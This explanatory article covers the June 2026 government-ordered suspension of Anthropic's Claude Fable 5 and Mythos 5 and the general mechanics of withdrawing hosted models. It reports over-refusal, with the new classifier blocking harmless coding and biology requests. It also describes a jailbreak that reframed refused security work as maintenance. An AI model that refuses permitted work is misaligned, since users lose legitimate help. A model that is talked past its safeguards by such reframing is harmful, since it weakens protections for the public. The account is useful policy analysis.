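# When AI developers suspend access to their own models pending government review

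## How a developer withdraws access to a model

On 12 June 2026 the US company Anthropic cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5, an AI model it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a government order barred foreign nationals from the model and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. AI developers sometimes withdraw a model, or delay its launch, while a government examines it. Most cases involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the usual worry is that someone could use one to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Some developers act under an order, some at officials' request, and some before anyone asks. A paused model, unlike a retired one, is expected to return, so a pause needs a restart condition that specifies what must be true before access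 returns and who decides whether it is.

### Three ways to sort a pause

Pauses differ most importantly in who decides on them. In an ordered suspension, a binding government order requires the developer to withdraw access. In a requested suspension, a government asks the developer to withdraw access without using a binding power. In a self-suspension, the developer chooses to withdraw or limit access without an order requiring it. Google's pause on Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024 was a self-suspension of a single feature. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites it as an example of a company restricting access after a fault came to light. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was an ordered suspension, although the order covered only foreign nationals and Anthropic complied by withdrawing access for everyone. A case can also change category within a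 day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model before they sent the order.

A launch hold delays or limits a model before its general release, while a suspension withdraws access afterwards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a launch hold in June 2026, when OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the US government's request. The delay disappointed people who were waiting for the model, whereas a suspension breaks software that already depends on it.

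A developer can also pause training, which halts the development of a model but leaves released models available. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to slow automated AI development. Perez points out that such proposals do not specify how anyone would stop a system already in operation. Likewise, a developer can withdraw a model from the public and continue training its successor.

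### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and the customer never holds a copy. The customer's program sends the model text over the internet and gets text back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. To withdraw the model, the developer sets those servers to refuse any request that names it.

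A developer can withdraw access to a model within hours. Anthropic received the order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That evening the software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted the model about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57pm, but the script got an error at 9:59pm, a little over four and a half hours after the order. The switch took about a minute for this one user, so Anthropic presumably spent most of the delay deciding and coordinating. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national dependence on foreign AI, concludes that an administrative order can remove a commercially hosted frontier model at any time and without notice.

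The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, and each copy then runs on the downloader's machines with no further contact with the developer. The developer can take down the download page but cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the first systematic account of how to pull back a released model, excludes open-weight models from its framework for this reason, calling the restrictions it proposes "largely unenforceable" for them. Anyone who serves an open-weight model to a large public normally rents computers from a cloud company, which can refuse to run the model, but cloud companies have no control over copies on private hardware.

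A hosted model can also become an open one through theft or a leak. A business partner that holds its own copy of the parameters can keep running the model unless a contract forbids it, so O'Brien and colleagues want such partners bound to follow the developer's decisions. Switching off a hosted model does not delete it. Training leaves many copies and saved intermediate versions on different machines, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes verifiable deletion of a model's parameters as an unsolved problem. This is mostly convenient for a pause, since the developer wants to restore the same model later, but a government that wanted the model permanently deleted would have difficulty confirming that every copy was gone.

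### The steps of a withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues based their procedure on cyberattack response and divided it into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The June 2026 withdrawal went through similar stages, and its notices and error messages show which parts take work.

A developer first has to detect a problem, which it can do by retesting the released model, automatically monitoring inputs and outputs, taking reports from outside researchers, and reading the news. Staff then have to separate real incidents from false alarms and from harmless events such as an approved security test. They may stop believing alarms if the threshold is too low, and miss important incidents if it is too high. With Fable 5, the warning came from outside researchers at Amazon, who found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

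Someone needs the authority to withdraw access, and O'Brien and colleagues ask for a written plan that names this person in advance. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model begins to hijack other users' requests at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the night shift leader shuts it down alone because the playbook allows it. O'Brien and colleagues also mention the cord that any worker can use to halt Toyota's production line. Developers' own published policies tend to be looser. The chip maker NVIDIA's leaves nearly everything to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it on rolling a model back to an earlier version, or ending its availability, if "significant misuse risks emerge".

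Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that he retained. That figure is probably too high for AI failures in general, because a system that somebody stops early enough may never enter a collection of harms. The more useful finding concerns incidents where a stop was possible but nobody made one. What was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical means for physical harms and for AI agents.

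The next step is to disable the model. Customers can usually reach a frontier model by several routes: the developer's own apps and API, the cloud companies that host it, and firms that resell access or build the model into their own products. At 9:26pm on 12 June, Amazon Web Services posted a notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 for all users in all regions. The request also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was available only to vetted organisations known as trusted partners. GitHub suspended Fable 5 the same day across Copilot, its assistant for programmers (GitHub, 2026). The next day, the web-hosting company Netlify updated *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) to warn customers that requests would fail until access returned. Vercel, a similar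 company, said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return.

A developer can switch users to an older model in its own apps, but when a customer uses the API, the customer's program has to make the switch. In *Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing*, a programmer describes how Anthropic's coding tool displayed a notice in the middle of a task, saying that Fable 5 was unavailable, and continued with the older Opus 4.8. Willison's script, which called the API directly, got an error message and the advice to use Opus 4.8.

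The developer also has to tell its customers that it is withdrawing access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest notifying safety-critical users such as mental health services first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. They also recommend deciding beforehand who gets refunds or service credits. An order that takes effect immediately leaves little time to notify customers in stages. Anthropic published a single statement for everyone, which included an apology.

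The next step is to fix the problem. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containing an incident from removing its cause, and warn that a repair can introduce new faults, so someone, ideally from outside the company, should test the model again. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers, and did not change Fable 5 itself. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Changing only the classifier is one reason a fix can take weeks rather than months. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often than the old one.

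Anthropic also restored access in stages. Mythos 5 came back first, for a set of US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the cloud companies to follow "as quickly as possible". Access through resellers was uneven. Zheng (2026) announced the model's return at Vercel on 1 July in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tested the restored model on Amazon's service in *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた*. It got answers through the US route but could not confirm that the global route worked, so customers abroad could still get errors after the model's return was announced.

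Lawmakers have given little thought to when a suspended system may resume operation. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume. O'Brien and colleagues propose an "extremely high bar" for restoring any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and permanent decommissioning if no robust fix exists, but they do not say who should decide whether a model meets that bar.

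### Restrictions short of withdrawal

Full withdrawal is the least selective of the five types of "deployment correction" that O'Brien and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper. The term, which gives the paper its title, covers any limit that a developer places on a model after release. A developer can restrict who uses the model, how often they use it, which features or capabilities it offers, and what they use it for, or it can shut the model down. It can also combine these measures. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company finds that customers' software agents are running a political destabilisation campaign and stealing trade secrets. The company keeps the model available but cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers.

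Shutdown also ranges in severity, from taking the model off the market, to cutting the power, to destroying the model. The paper also lists a variant in which redeployment is suspended until an independent review approves it, the closest option in the paper to a pause pending government review.

Google blocked a feature when it paused the generation of pictures of people, and OpenAI blocked a region when it cut off users in Italy. A developer can also cut off a single customer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that vendors document for running models, reports that Anthropic can slow, suspend or end an organisation's access for breaking its usage policy. It also reports that the company has not published its full criteria or documented a way to appeal.

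Blocking a type of request is the narrowest option, and it has become routine. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to the model and divert those involving offensive hacking, much of biology, attempts to copy the model and some kinds of AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model then answers, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

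Restricting a class of users seems less severe than a shutdown, but it only works if the developer knows who its users are. The June order was formally a restriction of this kind, but it led to a worldwide withdrawal because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. *Total Recall*, a commentary by the market research firm Forrester, argues that a developer with citizenship records could have kept the model available to Americans. It adds that the harder part would be making sure that resellers and customers' own staff applied the same restriction. A developer that wants the option of a partial suspension later has to collect the necessary data about its users now, which somewhat reduces their privacy.

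Later work has mostly fitted the 2023 scheme into larger ones. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats deployment corrections as one of several layers of defence and stresses that they need thresholds and continuous logging. The 2025 paper on emergency preparedness in China adds the suppliers of computing power, who could suspend the hardware that a runaway system needs in order to spread, and recommends regular drills. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, appeared a month after the Fable 5 withdrawal and drew on a survey of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked playbooks for incident response third among the most cost-effective measures in AI security, but not among the ten most important. The respondents seem to regard playbooks as cheap and useful but not very urgent.

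### A Friday evening at a customer's firm

An imaginary freight company uses software agents, programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out step by step. Overnight, the agents read shipping papers, fill in customs declarations and file them. They call Fable 5 by name, and at 9:59pm on a Friday, requests using that name stop working.

When access ends, new tasks fail immediately, which is easy to notice. Half-finished tasks cause more trouble. For example, an agent that has filed a declaration but not yet recorded the filing may file it again when restarted. Agents that keep retrying fill the logs with errors, and other tools the organization uses may fail at the same moment because their suppliers built on the same model. GitLab, a platform for software developers, had a similar problem. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that everyone who chose Fable 5 in its chat tool got an error,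 that error rates stayed high until engineers removed the model from the service, and that users had to pick another model by hand.

A fallback model would have let the freight company keep processing its queue. Zheng shows how a customer can give Vercel's gateway an ordered list, so that a request Fable 5 refuses goes to Opus 4.8 and then Sonnet 5. The fallback has to account for how the service fails. A withdrawn model returned an error, but when a classifier blocks an API request and the customer has set up no fallback, Anthropic's servers return a success code with a stop reason, which a program that checks only for errors will miss. Both of Zheng's substitutes are also Anthropic models, so they would have been enough in June, when the company's other models stayed available, but not in a suspension of all its models. Forrester therefore advises firms to prepare routes to several providers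 and test them beforehand.

Switching to a substitute model preserves the instructions, connected tools and waiting documents, but not the behaviour that the firm tested. An older model may misread tariff codes that Fable 5 got right, and the longest shipping files will not fit if it accepts less text at once. For the weekend, it is prudent to have the substitute draft declarations and a person file them.

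Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to start by tracing direct and indirect connections to the suspended model, including aliases and automatic routing that may still point to it, and to record when access stopped and what replaced it. Under an export control, which legally limits passing technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, a forgotten connection that foreign staff can use is a compliance problem as well as a technical one. The firm also warns that the replacement may need review, because promises to clients or industry rules may cover which model handles client data.

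The damage from a sudden withdrawal depends on how long the model has been in use. Forrester thought the June withdrawal did little harm to businesses because few had built anything substantial on a three-day-old model. O'Brien and colleagues had noticed the same thing about Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's withdrawal of its science model Galactica after three days. These cases provide little evidence of what would happen if thousands of firms suddenly lost a model they had relied on for a year.

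Compensation is unlikely to help the freight company much. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), which the UK law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote two days after the withdrawal, notes that most contracts with AI providers broadly permit suspension for regulatory compliance, and advises customers to find out what remedies they have left. A customer might then demand a guaranteed level of service, with penalties for missing it. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to consider exceptions to such guarantees for extraordinary cases, because promising uptime can pressure them to switch a dangerous model back on.

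Terms that help the customer leave avoid this conflict. Terms.Law, a legal commentary site, recommends a right to a comparable substitute, with notice and a minimum quality, and argues that firms that could change models without renegotiating their contracts kept operating in June. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026), which appeared four months before the withdrawal, adds clear rights to prompts, workflows and evaluation datasets, and an express duty on the provider to cooperate with the provider that replaces it. For the freight company, the evaluation data may be the most useful. Its engineers can test the substitute on Saturday against past declarations with known correct answers, and know by Monday which shipments still need a person.

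## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. It released Mythos 5 to the trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme it had started in April, when it withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers deliberately set to block a good deal of harmless security work as well as dangerous work.

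The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified officials of the release several times and that they had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a much stronger claim from Anthropic, that it had explicit approval.

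Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. A separate dispute followed over who could use Mythos. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026), drawing partly on Washington Post reporting, write that the administration approved 111 organisations for access and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off quickly when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the firm, denied any link with China.

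The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the same reporting. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. So Amazon's warning probably triggered a measure that part of the government already wanted.

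Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days on the market, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the subject came up by chance on a call with the White House about something else. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials with their own concerns, according to Axios. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the models banned. Jassy told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

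### The request and the answer

Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Both sides say this demand came before the order, but they disagree about how it was delivered and how Anthropic responded.

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials complained that he was unavailable. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for him around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. Three calls followed with about half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

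An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. An official described hours of trying to persuade the company. The deadline would have expired at 2:30pm, but the order arrived at 5:21pm, so officials evidently let nearly three more hours pass before acting. Anthropic could have experienced the day as an ultimatum while officials saw it as patient persuasion.

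Amodei treated the matter as a misunderstanding. He argued that the bypass was specific and less risky than a broad jailbreak that would remove all the model's safeguards. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, later wrote that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

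These statements are compatible if Anthropic was willing to work on the fault but wanted to keep the model running in the meantime, which the accounts of the calls suggest. Officials wanted the model paused before the analysis. They requested a suspension and, when Anthropic declined, ordered one.

One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the fault or pause access, "this would have never happened". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, repeats a senior White House official's description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". If these accounts are right, Anthropic might have avoided the ordered suspension of nearly three weeks by suspending access itself for a few days. But the officials had an interest in blaming the company, and the NSA had already campaigned for controls,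 so a voluntary pause might only have delayed them.

### What the order required and what Anthropic chose

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever they were. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the text, which covers "deemed" exports. Under that rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered a French student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign engineers as well as customers abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach. He relied on a power in a 2018 export control law, and Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an expert who said this was its first use. Lawyers dispute whether the law covers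 hosted models.

The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic suspended their access too because it could not distinguish them from foreign users. In that narrow sense, suspending access for Americans was Anthropic's own decision.

Anthropic had little choice, though. If it had kept Fable 5 open, it would have risked prosecution over every foreign user it failed to block. The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but applying could not help on a Friday night. Mythos 5 also carried this risk because, although Anthropic knew each organisation that used it, those organisations employ foreigners too. When Lutnick later cleared some of them, he had to exempt their foreign employees expressly.

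A better test of a self-suspension is whether the developer would have withdrawn the model without the order. Anthropic had declined to do so throughout Friday afternoon, so this was an ordered suspension, even though Anthropic made it wider than the order required.

Anthropic earned some credit for complying quickly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official had blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". A week after the order, President Donald Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that Amodei had responded very quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

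### How serious the jailbreak was

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the fullest public description of Amazon's report. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. The researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris calls this the everyday work of defenders and denies that it was a bypass.

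Anthropic tested other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. An American export control on Fable 5 could not keep a foreign attacker from using Kimi. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models that Anthropic tried on that task did so too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

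Officials were worried about the model behind the safeguards. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, though he did not give his evidence. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof". Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the threshold Mythos had set.

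Anthropic assessed what this jailbreak gave an attacker that other tools could not, and found almost nothing. Officials seem to have been considering what an attacker might gain from the next jailbreak, since Amazon had got past the safeguards within days of the launch. How far Amazon got matters for judging that future risk.

According to Anthropic, the bypass only got through the classifiers' safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block requests that are clearly dangerous, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and, as a safety margin, some requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone can therefore get a harmless request past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous.

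The officials could reply that a skilled attacker might get past the safeguards too, and only testing can settle that. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment includes the safeguards in place on 12 June, so it counts against the claim of an emergency. The NSA was more worried, but its view was reported only through unnamed officials.

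On this evidence, the Amazon report alone was a weak reason to withdraw the model. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos is a better reason for an export control, because a licence controls who gets a model, not how it answers. But that was mainly a reason to restrict Mythos, while the public lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic also objected to the process. In its statement of 12 June, it complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new.

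The officials' complaints were more about Anthropic's attitude. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one told Axios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, so the two sides had to find a weaker condition.

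Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a 26 June letter in which Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards for releases. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

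Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. Officials could review a list of about a hundred organisations, whereas reopening Fable 5 meant relying on its classifiers to safeguard use worldwide.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

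Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, according to the company, and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable 5's answers lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers only this technique and doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but the extra false alarms on ordinary coding suggest that she was right about the harm to defenders. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks. Moussouris later wrote of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hit defenders.

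Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, and these will probably outlast the classifier:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help test them.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes so that they can test them independently.
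- It will set up dedicated teams and reserve computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic had already worked with US evaluators on testing before release for nearly two years. The promise of wider early access still matters most for future pauses, because disputes about a model's safeguards can then happen before customers depend on the model.

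The restart condition stayed vague, and Lutnick decided that Anthropic had met it. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the exact terms of the company's commitments are undisclosed, and that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), described two weeks of work "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models.

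Personal relations seem to have mattered too. Lutnick addressed his 30 June letter to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown rather than to Amodei. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross and was instrumental in repairing the relationship. In September Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

### A scale for jailbreaks

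On 12 June, Anthropic and the officials had no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Two of its four criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble in practice. The last column below applies the criteria to Amazon's jailbreak, based on descriptions from Moussouris and Anthropic.

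| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | Low: weaker models matched the results |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack | Low: it unlocked one kind of defensive task |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Middling: simple requests, then several manual steps |
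| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already well known online | Low at first, higher once the press described it |

The draft has five grades, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). Amazon's jailbreak would probably have received a low grade.

Because the scale compares a jailbreak with tools that already exist, its ratings change over time. IT Brief New Zealand reports Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A model that revealed the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped attackers greatly, but today it would give them no advantage because any scanner can find the flaw. A given jailbreak of Fable 5 will therefore be rated less severe as competing and open-weight models improve, even if Anthropic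 never fixes it. That is reasonable for judging one jailbreak at a time, but it would be less reassuring if every developer's models were becoming more dangerous together.

In June, the scale would have given Amodei something better than his own word to offer on the phone, and Amazon a way to say how urgent its finding was. If both sides had trusted a low score, officials might have let the model run while Anthropic trained the new classifier. But a scale written by developers does not settle who does the scoring when a developer and a government disagree. It also would not have eased the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos.

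For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. The announcement does not mention pausing access, which officials had wanted on 12 June.

Anthropic also opened a channel through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* describes it as more open than most. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same technique to other developers. Anthropic does not pay them, and the channel covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. If the channel works, the next report like Amazon's may get a technical assessment before it reaches a cabinet secretary, although the matter reached Bessent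 in June even though Amazon had told Anthropic promptly.

### Reactions and losses

Allied governments that were using the models for cyberdefence, or hoping to, lost them because of a decision that concerned an American company and an American department. Shivaram reports in *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the episode a warning about overreliance on certain models. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing what the order meant for its citizens and mentioned both the models' benefits for cyberdefence and their risks. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers spoke more bluntly of an American "kill switch".

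In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner objected on practical grounds that an export control had shut allies out just when they were supposed to be using the model for defence. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, with Trump present, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

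Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 people, by Reuters' count, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. SANS, a security training organisation, agreed, arguing that capable attackers ignore export licensing and had already combined several weaker models into working systems, while many defenders had relied on one supervised model and could not easily build a replacement. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. He meant this as evidence against the controls, since blocking one model leaves the danger in place, but an official could equally use it to argue for controlling more models.

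The signatories know the subject, but they are also customers who wanted the product back, and most of them had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris had read it, so her judgement should count for more than the number of people who signed.

Customers' losses are harder to establish. Subscribers who got Fable 5 back on 1 July could at first use it for only half of their weekly allowance before paying extra, and Anthropic extended the period of included access to 12 July after complaints. Investors worried about the effects of a longer ban. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who wrote that if the move was more than a blip it was "not great news for U.S. tech firms". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled Anthropic's value 90 days ahead. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and $720 billion after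 it ended, when its median estimate was near $1.1 trillion. These estimates suggest that the suspension mainly made the bad outcomes worse.

Anthropic's accounts do not show a distinct loss from the suspension either. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The suspension fell almost entirely in the last weeks of the second quarter. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it began, and customers could still buy Anthropic's other models. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes this to stronger competition, disappointing releases and possibly the season.

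He also mentions the data retention rules that came with Fable 5. Anthropic had required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted in June that this carried "real costs". The safeguards may thus have lost it more business than the suspension did. The company still lists the June order among the risks in its prospectus. It warns that similar actions could follow and damage its reputation whatever their outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

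## What governments can order and what they can only request

Officials can ask a developer for anything, but whether it agrees depends largely on what they could do if it refused. In June 2026, Anthropic declined a request in the afternoon and received an order by early evening. Officials in the United States and Europe have three main powers they can use to cut off some or all users' access to a hosted model.

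| Power | Who acts | What they must find | How fast | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get the item | Hours | A licence application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Probably weeks or months | An action in the EU's courts |
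| EU data protection ban | A national data protection authority | A breach of data protection law | Days, in an urgent case | An action in the national courts |

### Export control by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exporting "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to certain destinations or users.

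The June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule treats a release of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an Indian engineer with a green card could keep working with a controlled model at an AI company, while the company would need a licence before a colleague on a temporary visa could do the same.

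BIS usually controls a new item by publishing a rule, but it can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter. The letter privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards public restrictions.

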